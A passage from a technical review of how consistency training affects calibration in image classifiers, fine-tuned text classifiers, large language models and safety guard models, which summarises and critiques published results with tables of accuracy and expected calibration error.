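Masking offers only partial protection. A threshold of 0.8 would exclude the (0.7, 0.3) example, but a threshold of 0.5 would not. As the network becomes more confident, more examples cross the threshold. Masking selects examples by confidence, whether or not the predictions are correct, so it works well only if the network is already reasonably calibrated.

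### Measured calibration of UDA on images

Loh, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-supervised Learning*, measured the calibration of UDA on clean images and compared it with that of FixMatch, a related method that uses hard labels. FixMatch takes the most likely class for a mildly altered image and, if the confidence is high enough, trains the network to predict that class for a strongly altered copy.

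They also tested BAM-UDA, their variant of UDA. It averages predictions over several samples of the last layer's weights, selects unlabelled images by how little those predictions vary, and raises the sharpening temperature from 0.4 to 0.9. The table gives CIFAR-100 results in percent. The last column again estimates average confidence, assuming overconfidence throughout.

| Labels | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
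|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | UDA | 44.0 | 49.1 | 93.1 |
| 400 | FixMatch | 56.4 | 36.6 | 93.0 |
| 400 | BAM-UDA | 59.7 | 31.0 | 90.7 |
| 4,000 | UDA | 72.9 | 18.5 | 91.4 |
| 4,000 | FixMatch | 74.2 | 18.3 | 92.5 |
| 4,000 | BAM-UDA | 75.3 | 16.7 | 92.0 |
| 10,000 | UDA | 77.3 | 15.3 | 92.6 |
| 10,000 | FixMatch | 78.1 | 14.7 | 92.8 |
| 10,000 | BAM-UDA | 78.3 | 13.6 | 91.9 |

The networks' implied confidence barely changes with accuracy, staying between 90% and 94% while accuracy ranges from 44% to 78%. On the easier CIFAR-10, UDA's ECE was only 5.0% with 250 labels, but its accuracy was 94.3%, which left little room for overconfidence.

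Loh and colleagues observed the feedback develop in training with 400 labels. UDA and FixMatch improved at first, but then test accuracy fell as their confidence kept rising and more and more of the unlabelled images they accepted had wrong labels. BAM-UDA avoided this decline. Its ECE was 18.1 points lower than UDA's, but 15.7 of those points came from higher accuracy. BAM-UDA also changed three things at once, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of weaker sharpening.

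Loh and colleagues found a strong correlation between good calibration and high accuracy across settings, and argued that calibration improves accuracy. Part of this correlation is automatic, because if confidence stays near 92%, every point of accuracy gained lowers ECE by a point, whatever caused the gain.

### Why FixMatch-style methods become overconfident

Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *Do not trust what you trust*, trace the problem to the hard labels. When the network predicts the same class for the mildly and strongly altered copies of an image, FixMatch's loss is the negative logarithm of the network's largest probability for the strongly altered copy. The network can always lower this loss by becoming more confident in that class, whether or not it is correct. After the early part of training, the two predictions matched for more than 80% of the accepted images.

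In tests by Mishra and colleagues on CIFAR-100, FixMatch and two successors with adaptive thresholds, FlexMatch and FreeMatch, were more accurate but worse calibrated than a network trained on the few labelled images alone. To improve calibration, they penalise logit gaps above a set margin, but only on unlabelled images whose two augmented copies the network classifies the same way. With 200 labels, this lowered FixMatch's ECE from 27.8% to 21.6% and its error from 31.3% to 27.6%. The 3.7-point gain in accuracy accounts for more than half of the 6.2-point drop in ECE.

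Rahman, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *CalibrateMix*, compared FixMatch with networks trained on every available label. The figures are percentages for clean test images.

| Data and labels for FixMatch | FixMatch, error | FixMatch, ECE | All labels, error | All labels, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | 29.9 | 21.2 | 19.4 | 6.8 |
| ImageNet, 10% | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 6.6 |
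| STL-10, 1,000 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 34.4 | 24.1 |

On CIFAR-100, FixMatch predictions with more than 90% confidence were less than 65% accurate, so even a high threshold let in many wrong labels. On ImageNet, FixMatch had twice the error of full supervision, but its ECE was only 2.9 points higher. Its implied confidence there was 66%, so FixMatch does not always produce confidence above 90%.

The ranking reverses on STL-10, which has a separate collection of unlabelled images that the supervised network cannot use. FixMatch learned from these images, made far fewer errors and had about a sixth of the supervised network's ECE. Unlabelled data can thus improve calibration when they raise accuracy enough, even with a loss that encourages overconfidence.

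Softer targets often improve calibration, but not always. *CalibrateMix* blends easy labelled images with hard unlabelled ones, and vice versa, mixing their labels too. It reduced FixMatch's ECE on CIFAR-100 with 2,500 labels from 21.2% to 12.7%. Rahman and colleagues also added label smoothing to SoftMatch, which weights unlabelled images by confidence instead of applying a strict cut-off. With 25 labels per class, ECE fell from 19.6% to 7.9% on CIFAR-100 but rose from 3.0% to 6.8% on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was already about 95%. Smoothing probably made the CIFAR-10 network underconfident. *Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) replaces FixMatch's single hard label with a set of plausible label distributions and also reports better calibration.

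### Consistency training on text without calibration measurements

The image results may not apply to text. Pretrained language models have learned much more before consistency training begins than the image networks that Loh and colleagues trained, and UDA's published text settings don't include sharpening. The text studies also mostly measured accuracy rather than calibration.

Leung and Tan, in *Efficient Semi-supervised Consistency Training for Natural Language Understanding*, tested consistency training at Amazon on Portuguese requests to a voice assistant. A small BERT network assigned each request to a domain such as music, shopping or video. The consistency loss was a KL divergence between the network's predictions for two versions of an unlabelled request. The researchers created these versions by back-translation, dropout, or pairing a request with the same user's rephrasing after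 a failed attempt.

They report accuracy only relative to a network trained on all 2.7 million labelled requests. The table shows this relative change, in percent, for dropout-based consistency training. "Unseen" means test requests that do not appear in the training data.

| Labelled requests | All, labels only | All, consistency | Unseen, labels only | Unseen, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
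| 2,998 | −99.0 | −12.3 | −98.2 | −26.7 |
| 26,989 | −67.3 | −4.2 | −67.7 | −9.1 |
| 53,978 | −2.4 | −2.7 | −14.7 | −5.6 |
| 134,945 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −3.1 | −4.6 |
| 674,725 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

Consistency training helped greatly when there were few labels, but with about 135,000 labels it did slightly worse than training on labels alone. The largest gains may partly reflect a baseline that failed to train, since the baseline's accuracy went from 67% below the reference to 2% below when the number of labels doubled.

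With 2,998 labels, back-translation did best, at 9.1% below the reference, and user rephrasings did worst, at 22.4% below. Rephrasings may have done poorly because users often rephrase a request after being misunderstood. Training the network to make the same prediction for the new wording as for the old one could then teach it to repeat its mistake.

Leung and Tan did not measure calibration. They reported false accepts and false rejects for three domains, and the methods sometimes ranked differently on these than on accuracy. But these rates measure how often decisions were wrong, not whether the network's probabilities were accurate.

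A smaller comparison suggests that the accuracy benefit shrinks as the pretrained model improves. Zhao and Yao (2022), in *EICO*, trained language models on six text tasks with 16 labels per class. A UDA-style penalty raised the average score from 73.96 to 74.52 with a six-layer model and lowered it from 77.81 to 77.74 with a twelve-layer model. Both differences are well within the variation between runs, and this study did not measure calibration either.

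Researchers working on disaster response have addressed calibration more directly. In *Calibrated Semi-Supervised Models for Disaster Response based on Training Dynamics*, Gupta, Gautam and colleagues describe miscalibration as a continuing problem for many semi-supervised methods. *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (2026) makes calibrated confidence an explicit goal in classifying disaster tweets with few labels.

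Correcting confidence after training is also harder in this setting, because temperature scaling needs held-out labelled examples. Zhao and Yao set aside 16 per class to choose the best version of each model. For a two-class task, that is 32 examples, of which a network with 90% accuracy would get only about three wrong. A temperature fitted to so few mistakes would be very imprecise.

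## Calibration results for fine-tuned text classifiers

Fine-tuned language models classify text accurately but are often overconfident. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong et al., 2020) compared BERT with a small convolutional network at sorting newsgroup posts into 15 topics. BERT was more accurate (87.4% versus 83.9%) but had a higher expected calibration error (9.5% versus 4.0%). A consistency loss between clean and altered text might reduce this overconfidence. However, text is harder than images to alter without changing the correct label, and few text studies measure calibration.

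### Which alterations preserve the label

Text has no natural counterpart to the five severity levels of ImageNet-C, because the number of changed words is a poor measure of the change in meaning. A little noise almost never turns a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, but deleting "not" from "The film was not good" turns a negative review into a positive one. "I'd happily have asked for my money back" shares no words with the original sentence and is also negative.

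A consistency loss does harm when an alteration reverses the correct label. Suppose a network correctly gives "The film was not good" a 0.95 probability of being negative and "The film was good" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The KL divergence between these predictions is 2.65, so a KL loss would penalize the network heavily even though both predictions are correct. The two-way JSD would give a smaller penalty of 0.49.

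The table ranks four alterations of "The ending was not bad" from safest to riskiest for a review classifier.

| Alteration | Possible result | Risk to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Small noise in the word vectors | no readable text | very low |
| Typos | "The endnig was not bad" | low, unless a typo makes a new word, such as "now" for "not" |
| Synonym replacement | "The ending was not spoiled" | moderate, because the synonym may fit another sense of the word |
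| Word deletion | "The ending was bad" | high if a few words determine the label |

Adding noise to word vectors is the alteration least likely to change the correct label, but it is also the least realistic, because errors in real text don't take that form. How the alterations rank also depends on the task. Deleting a word rarely changes the topic of a long news article, but a typo or deletion can easily change the answer when the task is judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Back-translation, which UDA uses, can reword a whole text while usually keeping its meaning.

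### Cutoff

Cutoff is the closest text counterpart to AugMix. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Data Augmentation Approach*, erase part of a training text by setting some of its embeddings to zero. Embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The method has three versions:

- token cutoff erases randomly chosen tokens;
- feature cutoff erases the same coordinates in every token's vector;
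- span cutoff erases a run of neighbouring tokens, such as two in a row from a 20-token review.

For $N$ erased copies $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the loss is

$$L = -\ln p(y\mid x) - \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(y\mid x_i) + \beta\,\mathrm{JSD}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x),\,p(\cdot\mid x_1),\dots,p(\cdot\mid x_N)\bigr).$$

Unlike AugMix, Cutoff also applies the label loss to the altered copies. Setting $\beta$ to zero therefore removes the divergence term but keeps the same kind of labelled copies. Shen and colleagues compared training with and without the term, which most of the image studies did not do. The baseline translation scores in the table come from earlier papers.

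| Task | Standard | Cutoff without JSD | Cutoff with JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, RoBERTa-base (accuracy, %) | 87.6 | 88.21 | 88.36 |
| English to German (BLEU) | 28.2 | 28.9 | 29.1 |
| German to English (BLEU) | 34.4 | 36.7 | 37.6 |

The JSD provides only 20% to 28% of each gain, whereas the penalty in R-Drop provided most of the gain in translation. On MNLI, the JSD adds 0.15 points, or about 15 of nearly 10,000 development examples, which could be chance. Raising its weight from 1 to 3 lowered accuracy to 88.12%, slightly below the result without the JSD.

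Shen and colleagues did not measure calibration on clean or corrupted text, and their method could improve or worsen it. If Cutoff erases the only word that reveals a reviewer's opinion, the network should become less sure, but the label loss trains it to stay fully confident. The JSD term pulls the clean and erased predictions together, which may lower confidence on the complete text.

The theoretical argument for the penalty concerns accuracy and is weak. Shen and colleagues cite a result that the probability of disagreement between two views of an input is at least as high as either view's error rate. This can't hold in general, because a classifier that gives every input the same answer always agrees with itself, however often it is wrong. The original result needs further assumptions, including that the views are independent once the label is known, but copies of one sentence overlap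 heavily, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge.

### HiddenCut

*HiddenCut* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) erases information inside the network instead of at the input. After each layer, it ranks tokens by how much attention they receive, picks a starting point among the top 40%, and sets the vectors to zero in a span 10% as long as the text. The vectors of neighbouring tokens keep some of the erased information, so this is less likely than deleting the words to remove the evidence for the label. The loss has the same parts as Cutoff's, although the divergence as printed omits the clean prediction's distance from the average.

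With RoBERTa-base, HiddenCut raised the average GLUE score from 86.3 to 87.8, compared with 87.3 for span cutoff. It also raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.8% on 588 IMDb reviews that people had edited slightly to reverse their labels. In one example, the edit changed "8 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 20". Ordinary RoBERTa still classified the review as positive, while the HiddenCut network classified it as negative. Training for agreement therefore need not make a classifier ignore small but important changes. Chen and colleagues did not test HiddenCut without the divergence term, so the term's contribution is unknown.

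The HiddenCut experiments did not measure calibration, but their accuracy on PAWS-QQP sets a lower limit on expected calibration error (ECE). This dataset tests whether a classifier can tell paraphrases from questions that share most of their words but differ in meaning. Accuracy was 38.4% for RoBERTa and 41.5% with HiddenCut. Confidence in a two-class task is never below 50%, so average confidence exceeded accuracy by at least 11.6 and 8.5 points respectively, and ECE was at least as large.

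### SMART

SMART penalises disagreement under tiny changes to the embeddings. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, choose the change that affects the prediction most, much as virtual adversarial training does:

1. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the embeddings.
2. Take one gradient step that increases the difference between the clean and noisy predictions.
3. Limit the change in each coordinate to 0.00001.
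4. Add the KL divergences in both directions to the training loss, with a weight of 1, 3 or 5.

A second penalty keeps the network's predictions close to those from a running average of its earlier weights. With BERT-base, the full method raised MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 85.6%. Without the embedding penalty, accuracy was 84.8%, so this penalty provided most of the gain. On RTE, a much smaller dataset, the full method raised accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%, and removing the embedding penalty lowered it by only 0.4 points.

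Jiang and colleagues report no ECE for clean or corrupted text, but one of their tests comes close to measuring calibration. Each MNLI example in the test had labels from five people, which show how ambiguous it is. If three people choose one answer and the other two choose different ones, the target distribution is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). SMART's predictions matched these distributions better than ordinary RoBERTa's did, especially when people disagreed. But the measure also improves with accuracy, and the test used clean text and the full method, so it does not isolate the effect of the embedding penalty on confidence.

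### Augmented text without a consistency loss

Adding altered text to the training data can itself harm calibration. Bihani and Rayz, in *Text Augmentation*, a 2023 poster from Purdue University, fine-tuned BERT-base for one epoch. They added copies of the training text with words deleted, swapped or replaced by synonyms, and used no consistency loss. The poster's text does not name the dataset.

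| Measure and alteration | No copies | 50% added | 100% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, synonyms | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.042 |
| ECE, deletion | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| ECE, swapping | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| Overconfidence, synonyms | 0.479 | 0.523 | 0.549 |
| Overconfidence, deletion | 0.477 | 0.540 | 0.566 |
| Overconfidence, swapping | 0.489 | 0.535 | 0.566 |

"Overconfidence" here means the average confidence of wrong answers, so a perfectly calibrated network that is right 90% of the time at 0.9 confidence would score 0.9 rather than 0. The values below 0.5 show that the data had at least three classes. Underconfidence, which Bihani and Rayz define as one minus the average confidence of correct answers, fell from about 0.23 to 0.16.

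Bihani and Rayz describe the network as underconfident before augmentation and overconfident afterwards. If this holds in every bin, the figures above suggest that adding 100% synonym copies raised average confidence from about 68% to 76% but accuracy only from about 70% to 71%.

The altered text may not be the cause, because adding 100% more examples doubles the training steps in a single pass, and longer training can raise confidence by itself. A fair control would train on the original text for two passes. A single pass is also unusual if the goal is a good classifier. *Calibration Error Estimation Using Fuzzy Binning* (2023) also fine-tunes BERT for only one pass, but to collect miscalibrated predictions for testing a new error measure.

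In *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2023) trained for longer and found mostly the opposite. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base for ten passes over the training data and averaged the results of five runs. EDA combines synonym replacement with random deletion, swapping and insertion, while AEDA only inserts punctuation marks. The table gives ECE in percent on clean test text, after training on 10% or all of the labelled examples.

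| Training | TREC, 10% | TREC, all | SST-2, 10% | SST-2, all | 20 Newsgroups, 10% | 20 Newsgroups, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.08 | 2.41 | 7.42 | 4.13 | 11.37 | 9.51 |
| Synonyms | 3.37 | 2.19 | 7.22 | 3.48 | 10.54 | 9.31 |
| AEDA | 4.68 | 2.35 | 6.69 | 3.70 | 11.49 | 9.85 |
| EDA | 2.83 | 1.87 | 5.01 | 2.95 | 10.52 | 8.69 |

Synonym replacement and EDA lowered ECE in all six cases, and AEDA did so in three. EDA also slightly lowered accuracy in five of the six, so its better calibration in those cases must come from lower confidence. On SST-2 with all labels, accuracy fell from 94.35% to 94.21%, while implied confidence fell from 98.5% to 97.2%.

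The two studies' results may differ because one network started underconfident and the other overconfident. BERT was still underconfident after one pass through the training data, and more training made it overconfident. RoBERTa was overfitting after ten passes, and varied text probably slowed the growth in its confidence. Neither study measured calibration on corrupted text.

### Calibration on noisy text

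In *Transferable Post-hoc Calibration on Pretrained Transformers in Noisy Text Classification* (AAAI 2023), Zhang, Yao and colleagues measured how far calibration worsens as text gets noisier. They first added character-level typos to Emotion, a set of Twitter messages in six classes. The table gives BERT's results in percent. The last column estimates average confidence, assuming overconfidence throughout.

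| Noise level | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 95.1 |
| 10% | 83.5 | 9.9 | 9.6 | 93.4 |
| 20% | 67.8 | 22.0 | 21.5 | 89.8 |
| 30% | 51.6 | 29.1 | 28.4 | 80.7 |
| 40% | 37.3 | 32.1 | 31.3 | 69.4 |
| 50% | 31.2 | 30.1 | 29.2 | 61.3 |

At 20% noise, accuracy is 25 points lower than on clean text, but implied confidence is only 5 points lower, so the gap between confidence and accuracy widens by 20 points. Temperature scaling barely helps, because BERT was already well calibrated on the clean text used to fit the temperature.

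The full benchmark covers Emotion, AG News (news topics) and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question). It uses typos, EDA, synonyms, and words with similar embeddings, each at five strengths. Zhang and colleagues also propose transferable temperature scaling, which adjusts the clean temperature to the noise:

$$T_{\text{noisy}} = (1 + d)\,T_{\text{clean}}.$$

In the better version, $d$ is the relative increase in the entropy of the predictions. If noise doubles the entropy, $d$ is 1 and the temperature doubles. The next table gives mean ECE, in percent, over all noise types and strengths. Ensemble temperature scaling mixes the scaled prediction with the unscaled prediction and a uniform one.

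| Data and model | Untreated | Temperature scaling | Ensemble scaling | Transferable scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, BERT | 13.3 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| QNLI, RoBERTa | 13.5 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 3.5 |
| AG News, BERT | 8.3 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| AG News, RoBERTa | 8.0 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Emotion, BERT | 21.7 | 21.2 | 16.4 | 7.6 |
| Emotion, RoBERTa | 24.4 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 6.8 |
| Mean | 14.9 | 11.7 | 9.6 | 4.6 |

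Transferable scaling removes 69% of the average error, compared with 21% for ordinary temperature scaling. It needs no labels for the noisy text. However, the published formula compares every noisy text with its clean original, which a deployed system would not have. Comparing average entropies over separate clean and noisy batches might work instead.

The benchmark assumes that noise preserves the label. In one example, synonym replacement turns "snap out of it soon" into "breeze out of it shortly", but the message is still clearly sad. If an alteration does change the emotion, the benchmark counts the new emotion as a wrong answer, which makes the network look more overconfident than it is.

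None of the tested networks used consistency training, so the benchmark provides a target for it but no evidence about its effect. Consistency training could also conflict with transferable scaling, which relies on predictions becoming less certain under noise, because a consistency loss discourages this. If a network stays equally confident but makes more mistakes, $d$ will be close to zero and the correction will not account for the extra mistakes.

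### Low calibration error and shortcuts

A classifier can have a low ECE because it has learned a shortcut that works on the test data. Suppose 95% of reviews containing "8 stars" are positive. A network that gives each of them a 0.95 probability of being positive is perfectly calibrated on these reviews. If someone then changes every rating to "8 stars out of 20" and the labels reverse, but the network still gives the same probabilities, its accuracy falls to 5% and it is overconfident by 90 percentage points.

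In *The Reliability Paradox* (2025), Bihani and Rayz looked for such shortcuts in five language models on eight datasets. They count a prediction as relying on a shortcut if the words that influenced it most are also among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label. On AG News, 92% to 97% of predictions met this criterion, yet every model had an ECE of only 0.01. One model misclassified a world news story about American diplomacy with "oil-rich Venezuela" as business news.

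Their broader claim, that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts, has weaker support. On a dataset of hateful tweets, all five models used shortcuts heavily (92% to 95%) but were poorly calibrated (ECE of 0.36 to 0.48). The criterion for shortcuts also counts genuine evidence as a shortcut, such as "awesome" in a positive review.

Their ECE values for two-class tasks are also hard to believe. RoBERTa has an F1 score of about 94 on SST-2 but an ECE of 0.45, whereas Kim, Na and colleagues measured 0.04 for the same model at similar accuracy. An ECE of 0.45 would require the network's average confidence in its correct answers to be below 0.6. The calculation may have used the probability of the positive class for every review, so that confident and correct negative answers counted as having almost no confidence.

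The shortcut argument doesn't depend on these figures, and it affects which alterations to choose for consistency training. If every altered copy keeps the words "8 stars", a network can satisfy the consistency loss by relying on those words. HiddenCut makes this harder by erasing spans that receive a lot of attention, which may explain its better accuracy on edited reviews.

### ECE with and without the divergence term

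No published study appears to report ECE with and without a divergence term on the same augmented text. Kong and colleagues ran the nearest test, comparing ordinary BERT with BERT trained with virtual adversarial training (VAT). They tried VAT perturbation sizes of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 and used the one that gave the lowest ECE on development data. The table gives ECE in percent on clean test text, averaged over five runs. WOS contains scientific articles and Yahoo contains questions, and the number after each name is the number of classes.

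| Training | Newsgroups, 15 | Newsgroups, 20 | WOS, 100 | WOS, 134 | Yahoo, 8 | Yahoo, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.24 | 11.61 | 6.81 | 6.74 | 10.11 | 10.54 |
| VAT | 9.07 | 11.28 | 7.27 | 6.76 | 10.96 | 7.92 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.42 | 8.17 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.18 | 4.24 |
| Label smoothing | 4.35 | 6.15 | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.89 | 3.61 |

VAT changed ECE by less than one point on five of the six datasets. ECE fell by 2.6 points on the full Yahoo data but rose by 0.9 when Kong and colleagues left out two of the ten classes, so the gain may not be reliable. Temperature scaling and label smoothing did much better on every dataset.

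Another of their experiments suggests that the training target matters more than the perturbation. They moved each text's embeddings slightly towards those of another text and trained BERT on a blended label with up to 10% of its weight on the other text's class. With a perturbation size of 0.0001, this lowered ECE from 9.24% to 4.48% on 15 newsgroups and from 11.61% to 6.76% on 20 newsgroups. The blended label discourages extreme confidence, as it does in Mixup on images, while training only for agreement between predictions on clean and corrupted inputs does not.

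VAT helped BERT recognise some unfamiliar text by its low confidence. For a network trained on newsgroups, the score for detecting sentences from film reviews rose from 21.7 to 29.6. This score averages F1 over confidence thresholds up to 0.5. When the unfamiliar texts came from five newsgroups left out of training, the score barely changed, from 2.7 to 3.0. Both kinds of unfamiliar text fall outside the known classes, so this test differs from measuring calibration on corrupted text.

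In *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification*, Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021) trained RoBERTa "students" to match the predictions of "teacher" models through a KL divergence. Better-calibrated teachers tended to produce better-calibrated students, even when the teachers' accuracy was similar. This is indirect evidence that a consistency loss with a fixed clean target could also pass on the target's calibration, whether good or bad. They applied temperature scaling to the teachers first, and doing the same to the clean prediction might help an overconfident network.

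The evidence therefore gives some reason to doubt that agreement under tiny embedding changes is enough to calibrate a text classifier on clean data. It provides almost no information about agreement under larger edits, or about calibration on corrupted text. The Cutoff experiments already include the two training runs needed for a direct test of the divergence term, with $\beta$ set to 0 and to 1. The test would measure the ECE of both on the typos in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, before and after temperature scaling.

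## Calibration results for large language models and safety classifiers

A text classifier gives one probability per class, so it is clear what a consistency loss compares and what ECE measures. A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, so its confidence can mean the probability of a single token, of a complete answer, or of all answers with the same meaning. Making one of these consistent across prompts does not necessarily make the others reliable. Guard models, which classify chatbot responses as safe or unsafe, do not have this problem because they give each response a single score. A 2025 study measured how consistency training affects the calibration of six guard models.

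### What to compare when the output is a sequence

The probability of a complete answer $r = (v_1,\dots,v_m)$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities:

$$P(r\mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(v_t \mid x, v_1,\dots,v_{t-1}).$$

Small differences in token probabilities therefore add up. Suppose the model gives each token in a 20-token answer a probability of 0.99 with one wording of the question and 0.95 with another. If only two tokens are possible at each step, the two-way JSD is just 0.007 nats per token. Yet the complete answer has a probability of 0.82 with the first wording and 0.36 with the second.

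Prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL), a 2024 method described and retested in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), averages the token distributions over the whole response before comparing them, which can hide even large differences. For example, a model that can write only "New" and "York" might, with one wording of a prompt, give "New" a probability of 0.9 at the first position and "York" 0.9 at the second. With another wording, it might give both words 0.5 at both positions. The averages are (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so the divergence is zero, even though the probability of "New York" is 0.81 with the first wording and 0.25 with the second.

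PPCL also feeds the model the reference answer while comparing its predictions, so, as Sadrieh points out, it measures agreement only along that answer. If a new wording makes the model start with a different word, everything it writes afterwards may differ, but the loss includes only predictions that follow the reference words.

In multiple-choice questions, the model only has to score a few given answers, but when those answers differ in length, its confidence depends on the scoring rule. Suppose answer A is a single token with a probability of 0.30, and answer B has four tokens with a probability of 0.70 each, for a joint probability of 0.24. Comparing complete answers gives A 56% of the total. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) averages the log-probability per token instead, which would give B 70%. The same model can therefore have a different ECE under each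 rule.

Different wordings of an answer can also share a meaning. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, describes a patient assessment in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same. Their probabilities are 0.45 and 0.15 with one prompt and 0.20 and 0.40 with a reworded prompt, so the urgent meaning has a probability of 0.60 both times. If the other answers keep their probabilities, a JSD over the phrases is still 0.054, and a consistency loss would penalise a difference in wording that doesn't affect the meaning.

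Grouping phrases by meaning does not calibrate the probabilities either. Dixon fits a further correction on held-out cases, which might lower a probability of 0.60 to 0.51. In the experiments, probabilities derived from the model's language were more useful than the numerical confidence it gave when asked, but they still needed this correction.

For models that use software tools, it can make sense to compare tool choices instead of wording. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) rename and reorder an agent's tools, match each tool to its renamed version, and use a KL penalty to keep the probabilities of choosing matched tools close. The agent can then write different text for the same action without a penalty. They aim to make tool use robust rather than to improve calibration.

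### Training guard models to agree on paraphrases

Guard models can be sensitive to wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example in which the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" has a safety score of 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" has a score of 0.41. Scores below 0.5 count as unsafe, so the guard model would flag the second refusal.

Pinneri and Louizos tested two sizes each of LLaMA Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, with between one and nine billion parameters. A language model paraphrased responses from a hate-speech dataset and checked that the meaning had stayed the same. For each set of $n$ paraphrases with safety scores $p_1,\dots,p_n$, they computed a shared target $\hat p$ and minimised

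$$L = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n |p_i - \hat p|.$$

With two classes, this absolute-difference loss, $|p_i - \hat p|$, is half the L1 distance in Pinsker's inequality, so it never exceeds $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. But its gradient is smaller than that of KL divergence for extreme scores. If the target is fixed at 0.35 and the score is 0.95, the gradient with respect to the logit is 0.05, compared with 0.60 under KL divergence, so a confidently wrong outlier changes slowly.

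The study compares three ways of choosing the target: the mean score, the median score and a "skew-aware" rule. The rule converts the scores to logits and uses their quartiles to check for a long tail on one side. It sets a low target, such as the 25th percentile, if a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, and a high one, such as the 75th, if a few score much lower. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it sets the target slightly below the middle as a safety precaution.

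If five paraphrases have scores of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.95, their mean is 0.54, and using it as the target would teach the guard model to call all five safe. The median is 0.40. Because the scores have a long upper tail, the skew-aware target is the 25th percentile, 0.35, which would teach the model to call all five unsafe.

The method uses no labels, so unlike AugMix and R-Drop it has no task loss to prevent collapse to a constant score. This risk is visible with the mean target, which often produced the fewest label changes but pushed scores upwards, and some models no longer rated anything as confidently unsafe. Those models also became less accurate on a separate safety benchmark.

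The method also depends on paraphrases that keep the correct label. In a test on sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, only 64% of the pairs that the checking model accepted were similar enough. Requiring at least 95% confidence raised this to 83%, but rejected about 85% of the suitable pairs. In one listed example, "Don't let anyone in" is paraphrased as "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would still let some people in. Training brought their scores closer together, from 0.21 and 0.90 to 0.12 and 0.44, but it isn't obvious that the two sentences should have the same score.

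### Calibration of the six guard models

Pinneri and Louizos measured ECE on BeaverTails, a benchmark of chatbot responses that people have labelled as safe or unsafe.

| Guard model | Before training | Mean target | Median target | Skew-aware target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 0.283 | 0.262 | 0.285 | 0.185 |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 0.256 | 0.229 | 0.249 | 0.183 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.137 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
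| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.101 | 0.103 | 0.127 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.483 | 0.444 | 0.476 | 0.423 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.483 | 0.464 | 0.489 | 0.444 |
| Average | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.287 | 0.242 |

With the skew-aware target, ECE falls for four guard models and rises for both Granite models. The largest reduction is 35%, for LLaMA Guard 1B, although the figure in the paper's abstract is "up to 40%". Average ECE falls by 0.031. The mean target leaves the average unchanged and the median target raises it slightly, so agreement with a shared target does not by itself improve calibration.

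In the paper's results, training raises ECE by 90% for the 2B Granite model and by 46% for the 8B model, although the paper says that training "maintains" the models' good calibration.

These results come from unparaphrased responses, so they do not show whether training makes confidence more reliable when the wording changes. One could test this by paraphrasing the labelled BeaverTails responses, checking that the labels still hold, and computing ECE on the paraphrases before and after training. The tables also give only one value for each model and target and do not report variation between training runs.

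### Comparison with temperature scaling

The next table adds temperature scaling. The last two columns give each guard model's best-fitting temperature, which is above 1 if the model is overconfident and below 1 if it is underconfident. The paper's two sets of ECE figures differ slightly.

| Guard model | Untreated | Temperature scaling | Consistency training | Both | Temperature before training | Temperature after training |
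|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 0.287 | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.120 | 5.00 | 2.82 |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 0.256 | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.118 | 5.00 | 3.22 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.073 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.130 | 0.045 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.484 | 0.322 | 0.428 | 0.220 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.484 | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.237 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

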